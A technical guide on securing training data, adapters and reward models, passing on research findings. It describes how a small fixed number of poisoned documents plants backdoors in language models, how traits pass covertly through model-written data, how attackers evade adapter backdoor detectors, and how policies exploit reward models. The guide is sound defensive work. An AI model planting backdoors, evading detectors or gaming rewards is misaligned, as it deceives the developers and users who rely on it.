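| PW.3.1 | Analyse data for poisoning, bias, homogeneity (too little variety) and tampering before use | High | Verify integrity, and provenance when known. Choose suitable methods, such as anomaly detection, filtering or fact-checking. Consider having a person examine the data |
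| PW.3.2 | Track where data came from, and document which data has no known origin | Medium | Tracking is useful even when it is incomplete |
| PW.3.3 | Include adversarial samples (inputs designed to make a model fail) in training and testing data | Medium | Test these samples and control their use |

Booth and colleagues do not say whether an organisation may use data of unknown origin, so the organisation needs its own rule. It could keep such data in a separate file, so that the team can retrain without it if a problem appears. For every other source, the record should give the date, the licence, the file's hash, and the person or model that wrote the text.

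The profile also advises monitoring stored data for changes and considering whether to keep it after training. Keeping the data lets investigators search it for the cause if the model later misbehaves. The profile recommends retesting a model whenever its developer adds a new source of data.

### Datasets that consist of web links

Some large datasets, especially image datasets such as LAION-5B, contain a list of web addresses instead of the items themselves. Each user downloads the items from the original sites, so two people who use the same list a year apart may train on different data. If a site's owner lets its domain name lapse, someone else can register it and put different content at the listed addresses. A hash of the list would not reveal this, because the list stays the same.

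To detect changes made after the review, the reviewer downloads each item and stores its hash beside the link. Anyone who downloads the dataset later recomputes the hashes and discards the items that do not match. This also removes items with harmless changes, such as a resized photograph or a web page with a new advertisement, so the dataset shrinks over time. Keeping a copy of the reviewed files avoids that loss, if the organisation has the space and the right to store them. Neither method helps with an item that was already harmful when the reviewer accepted it.

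### How many poisoned documents plant a backdoor

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data. Researchers used to describe poisoning in percentages. If an attacker had to control 0.1% of the training data, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text. The study came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

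The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They trained 36 of the models on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common ratio. The other 36, all of the two smallest sizes, received half or twice as much text per weight. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. They measured the attack's success by the rise in perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had clearly broken down.

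The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

For comparison, Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a common pretraining dataset. The 0.27% limit is nearly 1,700 times the share that was enough for the largest model.

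The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack, and the model behaved normally without the trigger. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service gave similar results. An organisation therefore cannot assume that plenty of good data will dilute a few bad examples. Data from its own contractors also carries some risk, since an attacker could get work with one of them.

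The study has several limits. The planted behaviours were simple, and the largest model was small by 2026 standards. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the safety training that developers normally do afterwards. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The researchers put the documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters.

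Reading a sample of the data is a weak defence against a small number of poisoned documents. If 250 of 100,000 documents are poisoned, someone who reads 500 at random has a 71% chance of seeing at least one. In a dataset of 10 million, the chance is about 1%. Searching the whole dataset for rare phrases that keep appearing with the same kind of answer is more efficient, though it can find only fixed triggers.

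### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Many datasets now contain text that a model wrote. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that such text can pass on a trait that nobody can see in it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the procedure:

1. The researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves owls.
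2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
3. They fine-tune a second copy of the same base model, the student, on the remaining numbers.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names the owl, although its training data contained only numbers. Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student shared a base model. They theorize that because both start from the same weights, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's answers also moves it towards the teacher in other ways.

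Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, concluded that subliminal learning was a side effect of training small adapters, because it vanished when they trained all the weights. But Feng and colleagues showed that this depends on the amount of data. With 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student whose weights were all trained named the cat 3% of the time, while a student with the smallest possible adapter did so 87% of the time. With 500,000 lists, both kinds of training passed the preference on strongly. A dataset that is harmless in one team's training can therefore be harmful in another's.

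A shared base model was also not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small students and compared them with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than every control did, and by how much they typically exceeded their own controls.

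| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Other experiments found little or no transfer between model families. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of preferences for three animals between OLMo and Qwen models. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students got better at counting letters by learning from a more capable teacher's output. One student reached 59.8% accuracy, a gain of 32.5 points, but a student from another family scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. Transfer between families therefore seems possible but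 weak. *Beyond Owls* also reports that backdoors can pass between models in this way, which is more worrying than the transfer of a preference for an animal.

Filtering the text therefore cannot replace knowing which model generated it, because the lists of numbers contained nothing objectionable to remove. Scrambling the data is not reliable either. When Tang, Anand and Paulo replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, matching only how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, 40–92% of the effect remained in Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo models.

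The dataset's record should name the model that wrote the text, its version and instructions, and any model that chose which examples to keep. Feng and colleagues describe a method that passes on a bias by selecting from existing pairs of answers, so even text written by people can carry a bias. If the generating model is unknown, or is an altered version of the model the organisation plans to fine-tune, the organisation can keep the questions and have a model it trusts write new answers.

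Tests after fine-tuning can catch some inherited traits, but the results depend on how the questions are worded and which system prompt is used. Many of Feng and colleagues' student models answered "Qwen" when asked for a one-word favourite animal, but mentioned the teacher's animal in answers to everyday questions. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned one student with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. The student named the wolf 97.9% of the time under that prompt and 0.9% of the time under Qwen's default prompt. The tests should therefore use the system prompt that the model will have when deployed, and include ordinary requests as well as direct questions.

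### Test questions in the training data

A dataset can also make test results misleading if it contains the test questions, because a model may score well by remembering the answers. This problem is known as contamination. Suppose 200 of 1,000 test questions are in the training data, and the model gets all of those right but only 60% of the others. Its score will be 68%, which overstates how well it will do on new questions.

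A program can search the training data for long runs of words that also appear in the test, though it will miss paraphrases and translations. It also cannot search the base model's pretraining data, which is rarely public. The safest test cases are ones the organisation wrote itself and never published. The organisation should set these and any near-copies aside before it assembles the training data.

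### How a low-rank adapter works

Most adapters use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model's weights are arranged in large tables of numbers, called matrices, and LoRA adds a correction to some of them:

*W′ = W + (α/r)BA*

- *W* is one of the model's original matrices, with *d* rows and *k* columns. It does not change during training.
- *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. These two are the adapter, and training adjusts only them.
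- *r* is the rank, a small number such as 8. It limits how many independent directions the correction can have.
- *α* is a number the developer chooses to set the strength of the correction.
- *W′* is the matrix that the adapted model uses.

Multiplying *B* by *A* gives a matrix as large as *W*, but storing *B* and *A* separately takes far less space. In Llama 2 7B, the matrices that adapters most often change have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. For one of them, with a rank of 8:

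*full matrix: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights*

*adapter: 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 weights*

The adapter has 1/256 as many weights as the matrix it changes. An adapter that changes two such matrices in each of the model's 32 layers has about 4.2 million weights, while the model has roughly 7 billion.

The value of *α* is usually in a separate settings file. Doubling *α* doubles the correction without changing the hashes of the files that hold *A* and *B*, so the integrity check has to cover the settings file as well.

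### Reusing an adapter or training one

Reusing an adapter makes sense when an organisation has too little data to train its own. *SCALE-LoRA* (2026) gives this as the main reason to combine adapters that others trained for related tasks. The adapter also has to fit the organisation's base model, and its publisher has to document the training data, which publishers often fail to do. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) examined methods for merging public adapters and found that they have several problems in realistic conditions, and poor documentation makes it hard to choose which adapters to merge.

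If the organisation has a few hundred good examples, training its own adapter is often the better choice, because it costs little and the organisation knows what went into it. The low cost also helps attackers. Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) point out in *PEFTGuard* that someone can train a backdoored adapter on a consumer graphics card.

Moving an adapter to a new base model is not simple. *GRAFT* (2026) discusses two existing methods. One works only with adapters trained under a special constraint, and the other trains a new adapter on artificial examples. *GRAFT* instead trains the old adapter further, which requires examples of the new task. An organisation with such examples could also train an adapter from scratch and avoid inheriting a fault from the old one.

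### Confirming the base model and comparing behaviour

An adapter is a correction to one specific set of weights. It will often load without an error on another model whose matrices have the same dimensions, such as a later version or one fine-tuned for chat, but it may then have effects its developer never tested. The acquirer should find the exact revision of the base model in the adapter's documentation and compare that revision's hash with the hash of the acquirer's copy. If the documentation names only the model family, reproducing one of the publisher's test results is a reasonable substitute.

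The next check is to run the same prompts with the adapter on and off. Everything else stays the same, so any difference beyond random variation comes from the adapter, and the tester can judge whether it fits the adapter's stated purpose. For example, an adapter for summarising contracts should not change which websites the model recommends. If the publisher has already merged the adapter into the model's weights, it can't be switched off, so the tester also needs the original model for comparison.

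Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested this kind of comparison on a small model that writes code. The backdoor made the code contact a different web address when the prompt contained a trigger. A language model reviewed each adapter using a short description of what the adapter was meant to change and a list of tokens it made more likely in six example tasks. The reviewer flagged 41 of 48 backdoored adapters, although the defender did not know the trigger. Presumably the planted address had become slightly more likely even in ordinary prompts.

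The same reviewer caught none of the 48 when it read a summary of the adapters' weights instead. Reading the weights worked much better on models whose weights had all been fine-tuned, where the reviewer found 40 of 47 backdoors and wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean models. When the description permitted the change of address, the reviewer flagged only one of the 47, so a vague or overly permissive description can hide a backdoor. Bulut did not test the method against an attacker who knew about it.

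Comparing complete answers is less sensitive than comparing token probabilities. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) notes that its behavioural test works only if some test prompts contain tokens close to the unknown trigger.

### Inspecting an adapter's weights

Detectors trained on examples have done much better on adapter weights than Bulut's reviewer did. For PEFTGuard, Sun and colleagues collected 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters. The tool computes the product *BA* for each matrix, stacks the results from all layers and passes them to a neural network trained to tell the two kinds apart. In the main tests it classified 98–100% of adapters correctly.

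Those figures apply to kinds of attack that were in the detector's training data. When Sun and colleagues trained it on one kind of trigger and tested it on another, accuracy was often close to 50%, the same as guessing. Training on three kinds at once, with some changes to the method, raised accuracy on a fourth to 90–95%. A base model with matrices of a different size needs a new detector, though in one test 100 example adapters were enough to train one to 97% accuracy.

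Sun and colleagues' results only partly support their description of PEFTGuard as robust. They argue that attackers who alter an adapter to evade the detector also damage the adapter. In one test, however, altered adapters evaded it 86.8% of the time and kept their normal accuracy of 97%, and their backdoors still worked 57% of the time on average. The attacker in that test had trained a copy of the detector on the same data, which is possible because the data is public.

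A newer detector needs only 20 numbers per adapter. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, start from the idea that a backdoor is a simple rule, so it should concentrate the correction in one direction. Any matrix can be broken down into separate directions with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from strongest to weakest. One of their measures is the share of the strongest:

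*concentration = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)*

Concentration is the largest strength divided by the total, so strengths of 8, 1 and 1 give 0.8, while 4, 3 and 3 give 0.4. The detector takes five such measures from each of four matrices in one layer, and a simple statistical model combines them into a score. For each of three model families, the detector classified all 100 test adapters correctly.

The test was fairly easy, however, because the backdoored adapters used the same two triggers as those the detector had learned from, and nobody had tried to disguise them. With only 50 clean adapters per family, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6%. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* also reports perfect separation using only the size of the corrections, on one group of adapters for one model.

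These detectors can sort many adapters quickly because they do not have to run the model. A flagged adapter is usually not worth repairing, since training a replacement costs little. A pass shows only that the adapter does not resemble the backdoored ones in the detector's training data, so the comparison of behaviour is still necessary.

### Testing combinations of adapters

Organisations sometimes use several adapters at once, for example one for legal language and one for a polite tone. The corrections add up:

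*W′ = W + (α₁/r₁)B₁A₁ + (α₂/r₂)B₂A₂*

The effects of two adapters on a model's answers do not simply add up, because some steps in a model respond only when their input exceeds a threshold. Suppose a hidden unit becomes active when its input exceeds 1, and each adapter raises that input from 0 to 0.6. Neither adapter activates the unit alone, but together they raise the input to 1.2. Two adapters that pass every test separately can therefore produce new behaviour when used together, whether or not anyone intended it.

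A backdoor can also survive when adapters are combined. Sun and colleagues cite research in which attackers spread backdoors by combining a malicious adapter with harmless ones. *SCALE-LoRA* argues that most work on combining adapters focuses on choosing them and setting their proportions, and that the combined adapter needs its own audit.

Testing every combination of adapters soon becomes impractical. Ten adapters can form 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations in all, even before anyone varies their strengths. It is simpler to approve a short list of combinations with fixed strengths, test each as if it were a new model, and set up the software to block any others.

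## Reusing a reward model or training one

Fine-tuning on examples teaches a model to imitate the answers in a dataset. An organisation that wants its model to give the answers people prefer also needs a way to score answers, usually a reward model. The organisation can download a reward model, train its own or do without one. A downloaded reward model is often good enough for picking the best of several answers, but it is less dependable for training another model.

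### How a reward model learns from pairs of answers

A typical reward model is a language model altered to produce a single number, the score, instead of text. It learns from pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. The Bradley-Terry formula, from 1952, converts the scores of two answers, *r(A)* and *r(B)*, into the probability that people prefer A:

*P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))*

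If a reward model scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 1, the predicted probability that people prefer A is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73%. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the answer people preferred, so it is 0.31 if they preferred A and 1.31 if they preferred B. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to lower the average penalty over all the pairs.

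Only the difference between the scores matters. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, so a score means nothing by itself, and scores from different reward models can't be compared.

Some newer reward models, called generative, write their judgement as text. They may name the better answer directly or reason about both answers first.

### Picking answers and training a model

In best-of-N sampling, a model writes *N* answers to the same request, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 10% of the time. If it makes 16 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9^16, or 81%. A perfect reward model would raise the success rate to 81%, while one that scored at random would leave it at 10%.

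Best-of-N doesn't change the model's weights, so the organisation can replace a poor reward model the same day. The drawback is that the model has to generate 16 answers to every request.

RLHF uses the reward model's scores to train the policy model, so the reward model soon has to score answers unlike those it was trained on. Deleting the reward model afterwards does not undo the policy model's training. Choosing a poor reward model therefore does much more harm in RLHF than in best-of-N.

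### Good benchmark scores and poor training results

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison of the two uses. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to give the highest score to the one good answer among four, so guessing would score 25%. The prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. The best reward model tested scored 84.1% overall, but only 66.3% on precise instructions.

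In a test of best-of-N, 113 reward models chose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, on seven sets of tasks. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their results on these tasks, where 1 would be perfect.

They then used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with RLHF. Before RLHF, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. A comparison model, trained directly on preference data without a reward model, averaged 60.3.

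| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Average after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine decent to good ones, built on Tulu models, with matching training prompts | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three poor ones, built on the same Tulu model as the policy | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two built on the same Tulu model as the policy, with different training prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

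For the nine reward models in the first row, a higher benchmark score made almost no difference to how well the trained policy performed. The lowest-scoring model, at 49.8, produced a policy that averaged 60.2. The reward models built on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at picking answers, but the policy trained with the highest-scoring one averaged 54.5, barely more than before training.

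Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to reuse a good reward model's published preference data and training settings instead of its weights, and to apply them to the model from which the policy starts. In their experiments, combining two public datasets, with about 270,000 and 80,000 pairs, gave a better average score than either dataset alone for every base model they tried. Going through the data twice sometimes helped too, although developers usually go through it once.

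The evidence behind this advice is narrow. All 17 runs trained the same policy, and only three used a reward model from a different lineage. Even those three were closely related to the policy, because the Tulu models and Llama Instruct all come from the Llama 3.1 base model and share its tokenizer. Malik and colleagues left out reward models with other tokenizers because they are harder to use in training, so the experiment did not test more distantly related ones.

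The correlation for best-of-N also has limits, because a fairly weak model wrote the answers. It was chosen because stronger models got so many right that the reward models had little to choose between. An organisation with a strong model may therefore gain less from best-of-N on easy tasks.

### Tests with other models

Later studies also found that a reward model's benchmark accuracy poorly predicts how much it will improve a policy. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families with 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted improvement even less well than accuracy on the prompts used in training. A separate reward model stood in for human judgement, so the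 results show improvement only as that model scored it.

Their explanation is that some errors matter more than others. A wrong score for an answer that the policy almost never writes has little effect. Some errors can even help. Suppose a policy often writes passable answers and seldom writes excellent ones. If passable answers get a moderate score, training may make them more common and then stall. A reward model that wrongly gave them a low score would push the policy toward excellent answers instead.

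Generative reward models can also choose the right answer for the wrong reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone upset about a failed presentation. The better reply is the kinder one, but a reward model might choose it for its bullet points. A policy trained on such judgements could learn to write more bullet points instead of being kinder.

Lai and colleagues compared two generative models with nearly equal accuracy on pairs from RewardBench 2, RRM-32B (88.5%) and Qwen3-14B (87.9%). When RRM-32B chose the right answer, its reasons didn't match the reference reasons 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B. They then used each model to train Qwen3-8B. Training scores rose in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B got much worse on independent tests, while the other improved.

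Across all the reward models Lai and colleagues tried, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with training results. The share of cases where the reward model made the right choice and gave matching reasons had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96. These figures come from one policy and only a handful of reward models, two of which the team had trained to do well on the second measure. The accuracies were also close together, between 73% and 76% on one benchmark, which makes a strong correlation unlikely. The weak correlation for accuracy fits the first row of the table, where benchmark scores did not separate decent reward models from good ones. The second measure needs written reasons, so it cannot be used for a reward model that gives only a number.

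*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) tests whether reward models can recognise what suits a particular user. Both answers in each of its 2,830 pairs are well written and accurate, but only one meets the user's needs. The best model chose correctly 75.94% of the time in its strongest subject area. There is only thin evidence for the paper's claim that the benchmark is a good predictor of practical results. Across six reward models, the rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for RLHF, and with so few models, correlations of that size could easily be chance.

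The raw results are more useful because they show how differently the same six reward models performed in best-of-16 sampling and in RLHF. The policy, a small Qwen model, scored 0.136 on average without a reward model. Best-of-16 raised the score with every reward model, to between 0.179 and 0.226. After RLHF, the scores ranged from 0.077 to 0.333, and two of the six policies were clearly worse than the original model. The training had no penalty for moving far from the original model, which probably made the bad results worse. The second-best RLHF result came from a reward model whose accuracy on the benchmark was close to chance.

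All six reward models came from different families than the policy, yet two of them more than doubled its score. A difference in family is therefore a warning sign, but such a reward model can still work. Reuse within a family has also worked. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) trained a small Qwen3 policy with standard RLHF and a ready-made NVIDIA reward model built on Qwen3, and the policy's win rate on a test of difficult requests rose from 2.8% to 7.5%.

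### What helps when training a reward model

Training a reward model on answers from the policy it will score seems to help. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compared a reward model trained on pairs of answers from the Qwen policy it would score with one trained on pairs from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The resulting policies had win rates of 26.8% and 22.4%, respectively. Using both sets of answers raised the win rate to 30.7% but made no difference on a medical test, so the extra gain may have been mostly in style.

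*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a similar effect for models that describe images. Retraining a reward model on checked answers from the policy made it better at picking captions, although its benchmark accuracy fell. An organisation can also combine reuse with training. The method in *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) starts with a downloaded reward model and keeps updating it on the policy's answers.

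*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares trained and off-the-shelf Qwen3 models as judges of creative writing. A larger judge, trained on Reddit votes, rated the policies trained with these judges on the Elo scale used in chess. When the judges gave only a verdict, the policy's rating peaked at 961 with the trained judge and 476 with the off-the-shelf one. When the judges reasoned first, the policy with the trained judge peaked at 803 but later fell to 501, below the 542 that the policy with the off-the-shelf judge had at the same point. Deciding when to stop training the policy can therefore matter as much as choosing the judge.

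The judges that reasoned were more accurate at every size, but they produced the worse policy in seven of eight comparisons. Training the judge longer did not always help either. In one test, a judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. These rankings depend heavily on the larger judge. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the verdict-only side's in 42, close to an even split.

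Training a reward model in-house does not guarantee a usable policy. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes training a judge to extend reinforcement learning to tasks that could not be checked automatically. The resulting policy improved in knowledge, reasoning and maths, but it began to turn one-phrase answers into full sentences, and its score on a translation test fell by 17 points. The developers did not release this version. They had trained the judge on another model's choices and had not compared its judgements with those of Indian-language speakers.

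### A general language model as judge

An organisation can ask an ordinary language model to score answers against written criteria, without collecting preference data. The score is usually the weighted share of the criteria that an answer meets. This approach did surprisingly well in experiments by Lai and colleagues. Qwen3-8B averaged 53.9 before training and 58.1 after RLHF with an unmodified copy of itself as the judge. It averaged 57.6 when the judge was a copy trained only to choose the right answers, and 59.7 when the judge was also trained on reasons. The unmodified judge therefore produced 4.2 of the 5.8 points gained with the best trained judge.

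The way the judge reports its score also affects the trained policy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained small policies to answer medical and scientific questions. Their algorithm generates eight answers to each question and learns from the differences in score, so it learns nothing if all eight score the same. Asking the judge to rate each criterion from 0 to 10 produced fewer ties than asking for true or false. With the stronger of two judges, ratings produced better policies in seven of eight comparisons, even though the ratings were less accurate. Asking for the verdict before the explanation also tended to help, though most of the differences were small.

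Specialised reward models can still be better value than general models for best-of-N. On RewardBench 2, one with 8 billion weights scored 84.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79.5%, although Gemini was better at maths. Newer general models would probably do better, but a judge that writes out its reasons is slow and expensive when it must compare 16 answers for every request. A hosted judge may also change without notice, and the provider's terms may limit training on its output.

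### Automatic checks

For some tasks, a program can check whether an answer is right by running unit tests on code, comparing a number with the known solution or counting the words in a summary. These tasks don't need a reward model, and the check works equally well for any policy. But as Shang and colleagues point out, unit tests never cover every case, and programs that check mathematical answers usually don't check the steps and sometimes parse the result incorrectly.

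Programs have particular trouble checking answers that people can write in several ways, such as equations. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a rule-based checker matched human judgement on only 5.95% of 168 answers, while OpenAI's o3 model matched it on 94.05%. These figures add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that the test contained only answers on which the checker and o3 disagreed. The checker is therefore probably much more accurate on ordinary answers, but the test shows that a language model is the safer choice when the two disagree.

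The organisation also has to decide whether to reward partly correct answers. Shang and colleagues trained a model to follow two instructions at once. When the model already followed one instruction much more often than the other, giving half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only full success could teach it both. However, a model that almost never succeeds completely may need partial credit at first.

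### Training directly on preferences

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but replaces the difference in scores with a measure of how far the policy has moved towards the preferred answer:

*r(A) − r(B) = β × [ln(π(A) / π₀(A)) − ln(π(B) / π₀(B))]*

Here *π(A)* is the probability the policy now gives answer A, *π₀(A)* is the probability it gave before training, and *β* controls how strongly training holds the policy to its starting point. If A has become twice as likely and B half as likely, and *β* is 0.1, the difference is about 0.14. The formula then gives a 53% chance that people prefer A, so training keeps moving the policy towards A.

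In tests by Malik and colleagues, a comparison model trained with DPO, which needs no separate reward model, averaged 60.3. The best of their 17 RLHF runs reached 60.7, so a separate reward model added at most 0.4 points, and most reward models added nothing. DPO also leaves the organisation with one fewer component to check, though it must still check the preference data.

Standard DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, which may become less relevant as the policy changes. An online version, which Raychev and colleagues used, collects new pairs of answers from the policy during training but needs a judge to compare them. DPO also does not produce a separate scorer for best-of-N.

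### A rule for each use

For best-of-N, an organisation should normally start with a downloaded reward model:

1. Use benchmark results for the relevant kind of task to make a shortlist of three to five.
2. Take about 300 real requests and have the organisation's own model write 16 answers to each.
3. Let each reward model pick an answer, and have people or automatic checks grade the picks without knowing which model made them.
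4. Keep the best reward model if its picks beat a random answer by enough to justify the cost of generating 16.

With 300 requests, each success rate has a margin of error of up to about six percentage points, so smaller differences between reward models may be due to chance. If none of them helps enough, the organisation can try using a general-purpose model as a judge before paying to train its own reward model.

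For training, the order is different:

1. If a program can check the answers reliably, use automatic checks.
2. If not, and suitable preference data exists, run DPO first. It is the result that any reward model has to beat.
3. If the policy needs feedback on new answers, try a capable general model as judge with written criteria.
4. If that is not good enough or costs too much, train a reward model from the policy's own starting model, using a published recipe, prompts like those in the planned training and some of the policy's own answers.
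5. Reuse a finished reward model only after a short training run with it has improved the policy on tests that the reward model does not score.

The last condition also applies to general judges and to reward models the organisation trains itself. The organisation should save the policy at regular intervals during the trial and test each version, because the best one may come well before the end. The best candidate for a trial is a downloaded reward model from the same model family as the policy. A high benchmark score is a reason to try a reward model, but the trial is still necessary.

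## Testing a reward model for biases and exploitable errors

A reward model can score 99.9% of a policy's answers sensibly and still make the answers users receive much worse. Suppose a policy writes a certain kind of bad answer once in 1,000 times, and the reward model mistakenly gives that kind the highest score of all. A user who gets one answer per request will seldom see it. With best-of-16 sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of 16 answers, the user gets a bad answer whenever the 16 include one, or 1.6% of the time. With best-of-1,000, the user gets one 63% of the time.

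RLHF can make the problem worse because it changes how often the policy writes each answer. In theory, training ends at

*new probability = old probability × e^(score/β) / Z*

*Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. As in DPO, a larger *β* keeps the policy closer to its starting point. If the bad answer starts with a probability of 0.1% and scores 10 points more than every other answer, its probability rises to 96% when *β* is 1 and to 13% when *β* is 2.

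Reward hacking means getting higher scores from a reward model while doing worse at what people want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to reducing many qualities, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, to a single number. Very different answers can then get the same score, and training favours the ones that are easiest to produce. Common examples are greater length, flattery and neat formatting, which are all easier to produce than a better argument.

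### How the true score rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when training optimizes too strongly for a high score from a reward model. They needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights instead. It chose between the answers in 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on those choices. They then used the smaller models for best-of-N and RLHF, and graded the results with the large one.

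The small models' scores kept rising. The large model's score, which counts as the true score in this experiment, rose at first and then fell. Two formulas fit the results:

*best-of-N: true gain = d × (a − b × d)*

*RLHF: true gain = d × (a − b × ln d)*

Here *d* measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original policy. It is the square root of the KL divergence, which for best-of-N equals ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*. The number *a* reflects the early improvement, and *b* reflects how quickly the reward model's errors offset it. The table uses made-up values of 1 for *a* and 0.25 for *b* to show the shape of the best-of-N curve.

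| N | d | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of *N* up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more preference data gave better true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original policy had the same effect on the true score as stopping earlier, though this may depend on the training settings.

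They attribute the shortfall to two kinds of error. Simple random errors make the true gain smaller than the reward model's score suggests. If these errors vary as much as real quality does, only half of any gain in score is real. The second kind of error grows as the answers become less like the reward model's training data, and only this kind can make the true score fall. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding longer answers well after the extra length has stopped helping.

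*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same rise and fall in methods such as DPO, using GPT-4 as the judge. An organisation therefore can't avoid the problem by doing without a reward model. Correcting for answer length did not prevent it either.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of comparisons, *M*:

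*largest true gain ≈ constant × √(the smaller of ln M and d²)*

They tested this with a 70-billion-weight model in place of people and with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion weights, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The formula fit well, although ln *M* without the square root fit almost as well. With either formula, the returns from more data diminish sharply. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 supports about as much extra optimisation as going from 100,000 to a million. The tests covered best-of-N and a mathematical approximation of RLHF, but no policy training.

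The evidence on policy size is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that two policies of different sizes overoptimised about equally. But *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites research in which more capable agents often got higher scores but worse true results than less capable ones. An organisation that moves to a stronger policy should therefore test its reward model again.

### Values inherited from the base model

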